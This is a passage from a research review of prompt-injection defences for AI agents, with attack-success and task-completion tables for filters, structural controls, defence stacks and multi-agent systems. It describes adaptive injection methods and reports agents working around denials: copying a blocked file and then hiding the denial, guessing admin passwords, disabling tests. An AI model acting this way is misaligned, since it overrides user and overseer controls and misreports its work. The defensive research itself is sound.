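| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
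| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

With adaptive attacks, the success rate averaged over the defences in each class and all five models fell from 21% to 18% for prompt-level defences, but rose from 9% to 13% for filters and from 1.9% to 2.7% for system-level defences. The adaptive figure is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues required each reported injection to be new. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher figure is the safer estimate.

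One banking case is almost the same as the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains text written by the attacker. PIGuard removed nearly all of the static injection, which addressed the agent directly. The adaptive version presented the attacker's account as an ordinary payment detail, and PIGuard let the whole bill through. The agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

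Across all the banking cases with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time against PIGuard and 10.4% against both Progent and DRIFT. They never succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE, which check where the account number came from.

Filters also did worse when the user left more of the task to outside content. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, 31% where some details came from outside content, and 54% where the content determined the action itself. The 54% figure is based on only 24 cases. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the success rate was at most 11% in every group.

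Some of the low rates came with a large loss of usefulness. CaMeL completed only 26.3% of benign tasks with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced benign completion from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its low attack success there is weak evidence that it would protect a working agent. ROPE did better on AgentDyn, completing 43.3% and 25.0% of tasks while keeping adaptive attack success below 3%. However, several of AutoDojo's researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

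The tests of Progent and DRIFT probably understate the risk. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against versions of both systems that used a cheaper helper model, then measured the attacks' success against versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions might do better.

More feedback did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues also revealed PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt failed, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The rewriting model changed its text mainly to get past the filter, and the text became less effective at directing the agent. Two layers can reinforce each other in this way, since wording that gets past one may fail against the other. However, Nasr and colleagues' search had many more attempts and found text that both got past a filter and directed the agent.

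### An attack aimed at Progent's policy model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written specifically for it. The attack targeted the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get the model to allow it.

The acting model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's policies. The researchers took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting, and repeated the test three times.

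| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack, though task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The adaptive result is much less informative because the researchers used a single template, which they wrote in advance with knowledge of the defence and never revised after a failure. Its lower success rate could mean that Progent is strong or that the template was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise made the text less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. The same conflict between disguise and forcefulness appeared with PIGuard.

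A weak acting model adds to the uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B ignored every workspace injection even with no defence, so a third of the average doesn't measure Progent's effect. A more capable agent might carry out complicated attacks that this one couldn't, but a more capable policy model might also be harder to fool, so the error could go in either direction. Repeating the test three times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the runs used the same template, tasks and model.

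The banking result also moved in the opposite direction from the average, rising from 1.9% to 3.7%. That is about one more successful attack among 72 cases, too few to show that the disguise worked. Progent's developers had reported adaptive attack success of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o, which is consistent with these results. Neither test included attacks that tried to cause harm using only actions the policy already allowed. LaunchSafe, the company behind the reproduction, builds security tools of this kind.

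### Guarding secrets with an output filter

Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a much simpler control over a longer period in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt, and an automated attacker tried to extract them through the chat. These were direct injections, and the chatbot had no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both the chatbot and the attacker. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting its best attempts after each round.

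The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. A fixed formula scored each response from 0 to 1, giving 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues considered a defence broken when a response scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input screening by patterns and a classifier | 39 |
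| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around user text | 84 |
| Ranked instructions in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of these together | Not broken in 500 |

After 25 rounds, the worst response that the most durable prompt defence had allowed scored 0.05, but by round 277 it had allowed one that scored 0.95. In every configuration that broke, the attacker made little progress for many rounds and then suddenly succeeded, so a short test could easily have ended before the attack succeeded.

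The output filter is ordinary code that blocks responses containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times as part of the full stack, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the figure may refer to each configuration.) The experiment shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot leaked secrets in other forms. The scoring formula also searches for exact text from the system prompt, so any response it would have counted as a leak was one the filter was designed to block. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both the filter and the scorer would have missed it, a limitation Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

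The shared method may also have weakened the attacker. With the filter in place, every attempt scored zero, so the search had no partial leaks to improve on. An attacker rewarded for encoded leaks might have found one. The researchers also saw attempts to learn about a secret from changes in the chatbot's refusals, which a filter on copied text wouldn't prevent.

Deep and colleagues also ran a test that is more useful for judging layers. They removed the output filter from the full stack and launched another 5,000 attacks. Twenty-three leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10. One exact secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret appeared in plain text. When used alone, each of the remaining defences had allowed an attack scoring at least 0.9 within 2,770 attempts. Stacking defences that an attacker can defeat by persuasion therefore seemed to add protection, although this was one campaign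 against one model, and a sudden breakthrough could have come later.

Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product by name. The paper's findings about the weaknesses of prompt defences agree with other studies, but its claim that only output filtering works needs more independent support.

### Attacks on both layers at once

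The strongest attackers in these studies faced only models and model-based checks. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per case and Kurakin and colleagues 320, while AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds and the attacker used against Progent had a single template. Differences in attacker strength therefore explain part of the gap between attack success rates above 90% against prompts and filters and below 10% against structural controls.

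CaMeL and ROPE should still withstand a longer search for better wording, because their rules don't depend on how an injection is worded. But the benchmarks fixed the attacker's goal in advance, so the search could change only the wording. A real attacker who knew the rules could switch to a goal they permit, or look for a source that the software had wrongly marked as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues say a full test should include forged sources, attempts to win the user's approval and side channels, but they did not try any of these.

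AutoDojo's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are the closest thing to a test of strong refusal combined with structural control. With no added defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 7 of 389 cases. They succeeded in two with either Progent or CaMeL, one with ROPE and six with DRIFT. Progent, CaMeL and ROPE appear to have helped even a model that already resisted most attacks, but the numbers are too small to show whether the model's refusal and the added control failed independently.

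Fewer studies attack whole stacks of defences. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past several filters used together, but they give no figures. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tailored attacks to complete stacks, but its automated search made at most five attempts per task, and it tested defences that change the agent's architecture separately. None of these studies tested a current frontier model protected by a control like CaMeL against a persistent attacker free to choose its goal.

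## Experiments that run several defences together

A stack of defences may have a very low attack success rate because the defences work well together, or because they have jointly stopped the agent from working. Chen and colleagues built *DefenseComposer* (November 2026) to tell these cases apart. They ran 13 defences alone and in combination, measured how the agent performed on ordinary tasks as well as under attack, and read the logs to find where stacks had gone wrong.

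### Sixty-six configurations of one agent

All 13 defences fit around an existing agent. Nine mark, rewrite or filter text before the acting model reads it, and two clean the text that tools return. AgentDojo's tool filter withholds the tools that a task shouldn't need. TaskShield uses a model to check each proposed tool call against the user's request.

Taking one to four of these defences in any order gives 19,045 possible stacks. Chen and colleagues chose five stacks of four and tested each one along with every smaller combination that kept its order. Including the undefended agent, they tested 66 configurations. The acting model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did 40 AgentDojo runs without attacks and 240 with static attacks in each configuration. Tests with other models, tasks and attacks brought the total to 26,222 runs.

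| Configuration | Benign task completion | Attack success | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% | 1.29 |
| Tool filter | 52.5% | 4.2% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans (a cleaner) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor (a cleaner), TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |

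The stack of four defences let no attack through, but it finished only two of the 40 ordinary tasks, so its 0.0% attack success rate is weak evidence of protection. The delimiters and tool filter together let through one attack in 240 and finished 31 tasks, one fewer than the undefended agent.

In a later test of 40 new tasks, the agent with the pair of defences finished 62.5%, which was 15 percentage points lower than the undefended agent. The gap was also 15 points when Chen and colleagues replaced the acting model with Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A 20-task test on another benchmark found no loss, but 15 points is a better estimate of the loss than the original 2.5. With the stack of four defences, the agent finished about half its tasks on the two other models, so the near-total collapse was specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its completion rate on those two models was still at least 30 points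 lower than the undefended agent's.

Chen and colleagues then used what they knew about the defences and their order to write attacks for three of the stacks, and ran 100 attacks against each stack.

| Stack | Static attacks | Tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and tool filter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
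| Stack of four | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The stack of four had the same attack success rate as the delimiters and tool filter, but agents completed far more tasks with the latter. Each stack faced a different set of attacks, so the equal rates don't show that the two are equally strong. TaskShield and CommandSans had the highest attack success rate, but they also faced the hardest set. They reduced that set's success rate by three quarters, while the stack of four reduced the rate for its own set by less than half.

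Tailoring alone may not explain the rise from 0.0% to 8.0% for the stack of four. In the 240 static runs, the agent never made a call that changed anything outside itself, such as sending a message. In the tailored test, 39 of 100 runs included such a call or a successful attack. The agent evidently did much more in the tailored test, perhaps because the tasks differed, and an agent that does more gives an attacker more to exploit.

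### Pairs that alter text and pairs that restrict actions

Delimiters depend on the model's cooperation and the tool filter does not, so their pairing is a small test of prompted refusal combined with a structural control. Out of 240 attacks, 32 succeeded with neither defence, 27 with delimiters and 10 with the tool filter. If each defence had stopped the same share of attacks in the pair as it did alone, about eight would have succeeded:

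32 × (27/32) × (10/32) ≈ 8.4

Only one did, and the pair's rate was the same on the new tasks. This suggests the two defences reinforced each other, at least against static attacks. Other text measures did not have this effect. Adding a task reminder to the tool filter left attack success at 3.7%, adding the injection filter PromptShield left it at 4.2%, and adding SecInfer, which checks content with extra model calls, raised it to 7.1%.

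Attack success averaged 1.7% across 13 pairs that combined a text measure with either the tool filter or TaskShield, and 7.1% across 13 pairs that only altered or filtered text. Most of this gap comes from the individual defences, since TaskShield alone had a rate of 0.8%. Pairs that included the tool filter or TaskShield lowered attack success by an average of only 0.5 percentage points compared with the better of their two defences alone, while text-only pairs lowered it by 0.3. The pair of delimiters and the tool filter accounted for more than half of that 0.5-point average.

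Both kinds of pair also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. Compared with the defence in each pair that allowed more tasks to be completed alone, completion fell by an average of 16.0 percentage points in pairs with an action control and 19.8 points in pairs without one. Chen and colleagues also combined the tool filter with TaskShield, both of which restrict the agent's actions. No attack succeeded against this pair, but the agent completed 20.0% of tasks, compared with 52.5% and 57.5% when the two defences ran separately.

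### Why the stack of four stopped working

The smaller combinations show what happens when one defence is missing from the stack.

| Defence removed | Benign task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| TaskShield | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| CommandSans | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Without CommandSans, the agent finished 23 tasks instead of two, and one attack in 240 succeeded. With CommandSans alone, the agent still completed 72.5% of tasks. The collapse required both CommandSans and TaskShield in the stack.

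Three of the researchers compared the logs of the 38 failed tasks with logs of the same tasks under single defences and smaller stacks. In six cases, one defence caused the same failure on its own. In 18, the failure appeared only when the defences ran together, and in 12, an earlier defence had changed or removed something that a later one used. Two cases were unclear. Chen and colleagues attribute 30 of the 38 failures (79%) to interactions between defences. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call, which a model can also produce by chance, so some of the 18 may not be true interactions.

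To find the causes, the researchers replayed individual tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the acting model, changing one thing at a time. Some failures came from lost information. In one task, the user asked the agent to send an exact message to the most active person on Slack. A defence that paraphrases text also rewrote the user's request, changing "Congrats" to "Congratulations", so the agent sent the wrong words to the right person. The agent succeeded when the researchers kept the original request. A real user might not mind that change, but the same defence could alter a payment reference that has to match exactly.

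In another Slack task, TaskShield blocked a message to the largest channel because it had not received the membership lists that the agent used to choose the channel. Forwarding the lists fixed the problem in three repeated comparisons, and withholding them brought it back. TaskShield failed the same way when used alone, so stacking did not cause the failure.

Other failures came from running defences in the wrong order. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have left this seven-character title alone. But Spotlighting ran first and inserted two eight-character markers, making the title 23 characters long. CommandSans then removed "Help" as a possible command, and the agent wrote only "me". With the order reversed, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs.

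Some defences also changed data they should have left alone. In one task, Spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID number, "3". The agent passed the marked ID to the file-editing tool, which reported that the file did not exist. Exempting ID numbers from marking fixed the problem. An invoice assistant could fail in the same way if a defence added characters to an account number.

### What the repairs achieved

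Chen and colleagues tested three repairs on the full set of tasks and attacks.

| Stack | Repair | Benign task completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, text extraction, repeated request and TaskShield | Keep the user's original request | 32.5% → 40.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | Keep a record of where cleaned text came from | 5.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
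| Delimiters, tool filter and CommandSans | Keep the delimiters after cleaning | 50.0% → 52.5% | 3.3% → 0.0% |

The second repair to the connection raised the completion rate of the stack of four defences sevenfold, but removing CommandSans had raised it more, to 57.5%.

The third stack is the best evidence that an extra layer can make an agent less safe. With only delimiters and the tool filter, one of 240 attacks succeeded. Adding CommandSans raised this to eight because it deleted the delimiters that marked which text the model should distrust, much as Kim and colleagues warned a sanitiser might. The repair reduced the number of successful attacks to zero.

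The researchers turned their findings into 11 rules and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair six pairs of defences. Across eight tasks, average completion was 66.7% before repair, 85.4% when Codex saw only the source code and 100% when it also had the rules. Without the rules, Codex damaged one pair that had been working perfectly, cutting its completion to 71.4%. No attack succeeded even before the repairs, so this test provides little evidence about security.

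*The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences against false entries in an agent's memory. Wrapping the defences around one another cut one of them off from the memory store, and every question failed until the researchers fixed the fault. They point out that a silent fault of this kind could have been mistaken for a valid result.

The order in which defences run can affect how many tasks an agent completes, even when it makes little difference to attack success. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, combined a module that extracts only the data the agent needs with one that removes text that triggers tool calls. With either order, the strongest of their static attacks succeeded at most 0.53% of the time on three models, compared with 22% to 30% without a defence. Benign task completion was 1 to 8 percentage points higher on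 all three models when extraction ran first, but still 13 to 38 points lower than without a defence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither module stops an attacker from replacing a payee's details.

### CaMeL and MELON on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues tested CaMeL and MELON separately because both change how the agent runs. They also recorded how many attacked runs included a state-changing call, meaning one that sends, pays, books or edits something. This measure includes calls the user wanted.

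| System | Benign task completion | Attack success | Runs with a state-changing call or successful attack | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |
| MELON | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| Spotlighting and MELON | 55.0% | 0.8% | 34.2% | 1.64 |
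| MELON and tool filter | 25.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.85 |
| Spotlighting and Progent | 35.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 2.36 |

The delimiters and tool filter still allowed state-changing calls in nearly half of the attacked runs. Many of these calls were probably legitimate, since the agent completed the user's task in 75.0% of attacked runs and many tasks involve sending or editing something. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal, so some of the calls may have done harm that the 0.4% attack success rate doesn't count.

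CaMeL's zero may reflect lost usefulness as much as safety. It completed 27.1% of tasks under attack without making any state-changing calls, so those tasks must have needed only reading. An invoice assistant that behaved this way would make no payments at all, whether to the right account or the wrong one.

The zeros may also be unreliable. MELON completed 48.3% of tasks under attack both alone and with Spotlighting, yet state-changing calls appeared in 0.0% of runs alone and 34.2% with Spotlighting. Missing log entries in the MELON-only runs would explain this, and the same problem could have affected CaMeL.

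Spotlighting with Progent combines a prompt measure with a structural control. But Chen and colleagues did not report Progent alone, so the result doesn't show what Spotlighting added.

### A retrieval chatbot with three layers

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested every combination of three layers of defence. Their chatbot answers customer questions using documents from a knowledge base, which an attacker may be able to edit. Layer 1 screens the user's message with patterns and a classifier. Layer 2 scans retrieved documents, labels each piece of text by source, and instructs the model to respect the ranking of sources. Layer 3 checks the answer before the user sees it.

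The results are averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all older models.

| Layers | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full stack reduced the attack success rate by 60.1 percentage points, less than the 79.6-point sum of the layers' separate reductions. This contradicts Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. A weaker version of the claim does hold. If each layer had let through the same share of attacks in the stack as it did alone, 17.3% of attacks would have succeeded, but only 11.3% did. One likely reason is that the layers inspect different text. Layer 1, for example, does not inspect the retrieved documents.

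The false-alarm rate is harder to believe. The full stack had a lower rate than five of the six smaller combinations, including layer 1 alone. But layer 1 examines the user's message before the other layers act, so the full stack should also stop every harmless message that layer 1 stops when run alone. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rate to layer 2 reducing the number of injections that reach layer 3. That can't be the reason, because they measured false alarms on 224 harmless questions, which contained no injections. The settings may have differed between runs, or the figures may contain an error.

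The paper also describes sources for 2,240 attack examples, but the dataset contains 2,840. It classes five of the 32 successful attacks as spread over several messages, although every test used a single message. The attacks were static, and the chatbot had no tools for a structural control to restrict. The study suggests that checks at different points can complement one another, but it is not good evidence that adding layers reduces false alarms.

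### Six agents with controls between them

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. One agent coordinates the others, and an agent that follows a planted instruction can pass it on in a message that the next agent trusts. The researchers tested 14 attack routes with 50 texts each.

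The experiment began with safety instructions in the system prompts and added four defences. Messages carry a cryptographic signature and a record of their origin. A sanitiser checks all text entering or leaving an agent, partly with a classifier. Role permissions limit each agent to certain tools, and a monitor looks for unusual communication. The table gives attack success by route.

| Defences | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
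|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With role permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the full stack reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The figures in the last row average 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, so one of the reported numbers must be wrong, but the reduction is close to 90% either way. In each column, a single defence accounts for most of the reduction, so the stack works mainly by covering more routes, and much less by stopping the same attack several times.

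Role permissions are the clearest structural control in this stack. They stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time. The successful attacks must have worked without a forbidden tool, for example by corrupting an analysis that another agent relied on.

A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a compromised agent can still sign a harmful one. The paper includes this kind of attack and reports that signing prevents it, but does not make clear how.

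Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, which is a serious omission given the results from *DefenseComposer*. They tested no pairs of defences, and they refined their attacks only against the prompt instructions. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and each attack rate is the highest among the three models.

### Varying the model and the control separately

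To measure how trained refusal combines with a structural control, an experiment needs four versions of an agent: an ordinary model and one trained to refuse injections, each with and without the control. Most of these experiments keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. Those that do change the model compare models that differ in much more than refusal.

Chen and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, its MetaSecAlign version, and the MetaSecAlign version with the tool filter. All three finished only two of 40 tasks and none followed an attack, so the test shows nothing about how the defences combine.

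Their comparison of three ordinary models is more informative.

| Acting model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, delimiters and tool filter | Benign task completion, no defence | Benign task completion, delimiters and tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3% | 0.4% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 12.5% | 0.4% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.8% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 67.5% |

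Without any defence, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed only two of 240 attacks. Adding the pair stopped both but lowered benign completion by 15 points. The drop was as large on Qwen-Max, where the pair stopped about 29 attacks. When a model already resists most attacks, a control has fewer left to stop but can reduce benign completion just as much. However, these attacks were static, and the control would probably have more to stop against a persistent attacker.

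Other studies test both kinds of defence on the same cases without combining them. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, the same rate as with no defence. With CaMeL, the rate was 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. *SecPO* (2026), which introduces another training method, describes its hardened model as compatible with any system-level defence, but how well the two work together still has to be measured.

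*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. Its main comparison of defences covered five models but no structural controls. On tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, anti-injection instructions in the prompt cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two separate guard models left it at about 44%.

The study also shows why results from one model may not apply to another. Rewriting untrusted text lowered attack success by an average of 16.3 percentage points across five models, but raised it on two of them. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, keeping the model the same, and only 102 succeeded again. The change of software probably contributed to the drop, but some of the attacks might also have failed if repeated in the original software.

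*LivePI* tested five models in OpenClaw, an agent with access to real test accounts. Without an added defence, attack success ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then added a pattern filter and fixed rules for tool calls to the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, and attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. They wrote seven of the rules for the test environment and counted calls sent for human review as stopped. They did not test the defence on the other four models, so they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the model.

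In the undefended runs, a fault in the software overrode differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 2% of the injections in emails and none of those in local files, while GPT-5.3-Codex followed 20% and 34%. But in group chats, all five models followed every injection, because OpenClaw gave messages from other group members the same role as messages from the user.

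## What an agent does after a structural control blocks it

Most of these experiments count a blocked call as a success for the defence. In a working agent, the run usually continues after a block. The acting model receives a message that the call failed, then chooses its next action. If an injection prompted the call, the model has already failed to refuse it once, and the injection is still in the context.

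Suppose the invoice assistant has accepted the fake supplier email as genuine and tries to pay the new account. The payment tool accepts only saved payees, so the software denies the call. The assistant could then:

- stop, and tell the user that an email asked for payment to an unknown account
- repair the call, by paying the account already saved for the supplier
- repeat the call unchanged
- look for another route to the same end, such as adding the new account to the saved payees and paying again

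Repeating a blocked call rarely helps, because a fixed rule gives the same result until something it checks changes. Trying another route could let the blocked attack succeed. It would also look like good work, because the user wants the bill paid, the supplier seems to have changed banks, and adding the missing payee resembles a setup step that nobody has done yet. A capable, helpful model may therefore treat the denial as an obstacle to work around.

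Even if the assistant stops, the user may save the account and complete the attack by hand unless the assistant tells them where the account number came from.

### Detours around a denial

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents try another way to do a blocked action when nobody is attacking them. In the three agent programs whose code they inspected, the model receives a denial as text in place of the tool's output, just as it does a technical error. They built 43 simulated scenarios in which the agent's first call fails and a second tool, which no rule covers, can achieve the same effect. Using the second tool is appropriate if the first call failed because of a technical fault, but not if it was denied.

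Nine low-cost models could largely tell denials from faults. On ordinary requests, they switched to the second tool after 3% to 30% of denials and 17% to 67% of faults. But when the denial included a sentence suggesting the second tool if the first was unavailable, a hint developers often put in error messages, seven of the nine models reached the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. The other two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, mostly ignored the hint, but they also recovered less often from real faults. Across all nine models, the rate was similar for high-risk actions (62%) and medium-risk ones (60%).

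A test with real file tools produced the same behaviour. A rule blocked GPT-4o-mini from moving a customer list into a folder shared with an outside company. The model stopped and told the user why in all ten runs without the hint. With the hint, it copied the list into the folder in nine runs, using a tool that neither the hint nor the rule mentioned, and then reported success without telling the user about the denial.

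The rule was also too narrow, since it covered moving the file but not copying it. Lian and colleagues propose that a denial should apply to the effect, so that once the software has denied an effect, no later call may produce it. On four models, removing hints from denials cut detours on high-risk actions from 63% to 18%, and adding a memory of denied effects cut them to zero. Agents still recovered from 82% of faults, compared with 83% without a defence. A second model acting as a guard stopped most detours but also blocked most legitimate recoveries.

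The memory works only if the software can detect that two different calls have the same effect. For the invoice assistant, the software would have to connect saving a new payee with the payment it had just denied.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Coding agents often keep working long after they have enough evidence that they are blocked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they couldn't finish without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. On average, the agents had enough evidence of the problem after about 7.5 steps, then made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34.0% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit. In 3.89% they tried something unsafe after the evidence was clear, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test.

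The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts fell to 0.68%. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they hadn't verified their work, so an explicit way to ask for help seems to matter. The tool didn't help every model equally. Qwen3-Coder 30B used it in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have. In ten other runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that they could have cleared by trying again.

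These blocks were faults in the environment, not denials under a security policy, and no attacker was pushing the agent to continue. An agent that has accepted an injected instruction may be less willing to hand over. The tool is still easy to add, and for the invoice assistant it could include a field for the source of the disputed account number.

### Explaining the broken rule

LeanGuard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) compares a denial without explanation with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The comparison used five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks.

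When denials came without explanations, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct denied actions. With explanations, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct denied actions. The table gives the totals for all five models. An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the call then went through.

| Measure | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
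|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per denied action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Recovered actions | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task completion | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Blocked calls fell by 264, and less than half of that drop came from agents repeating denied actions less often. At the old rate of repetition, the 526 denied actions would have produced about 834 blocked calls, so about 149 of the 264 came from agents attempting fewer forbidden actions. The explanations may have taught agents the rules, but the runs also differed by chance before any denial occurred.

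Compared with bare denials, denials with explanations led to significantly more recoveries (p = 0.02), but the rise in task completion was not significant (p = 0.13). Completion rose by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points on four models and fell from 75.9% to 71.2% on the largest. Explanations probably didn't cause most of that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only with bare denials, it received no denials in the explanation condition and so saw no explanations. Unguarded agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Bare denials lowered that rate significantly (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with explanations could be chance (p = 0.21).

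The recovery rate was 9.1%, but many denials shouldn't lead to a recovery. Of 1,613 policy denials, 344 concerned actions the agent had already taken or that the policy never allows. Another 252 needed only different argument values. For 88 of those, an automatic search found a corrected call and proved that the rules permit it, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran afterwards, so no agent received the corrections.

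### Suggesting a permitted call

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to translate company manuals into formal rules about the order of calls and their arguments. When a call breaks a rule, the software quotes the relevant passage to the agent and proposes a call that the rules allow, either a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments. For example, if an agent tries to book business class without a valid reason, the software proposes the same booking in economy.

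The researchers counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini went from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gains could be noise.

These comparisons are with an unguarded agent, so they don't isolate the value of the suggestion. Comparing MENTOR with AgentSpec is a better test, because AgentSpec is also a guard and used rules from the same translation process, but didn't propose a next step. On one set of workplace tasks, the small model Gemma 4 scored 51% unguarded, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 10-point gain over AgentSpec is only suggestive. MENTOR also reminds agents of unfinished duties, which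 may account for some of the gain.

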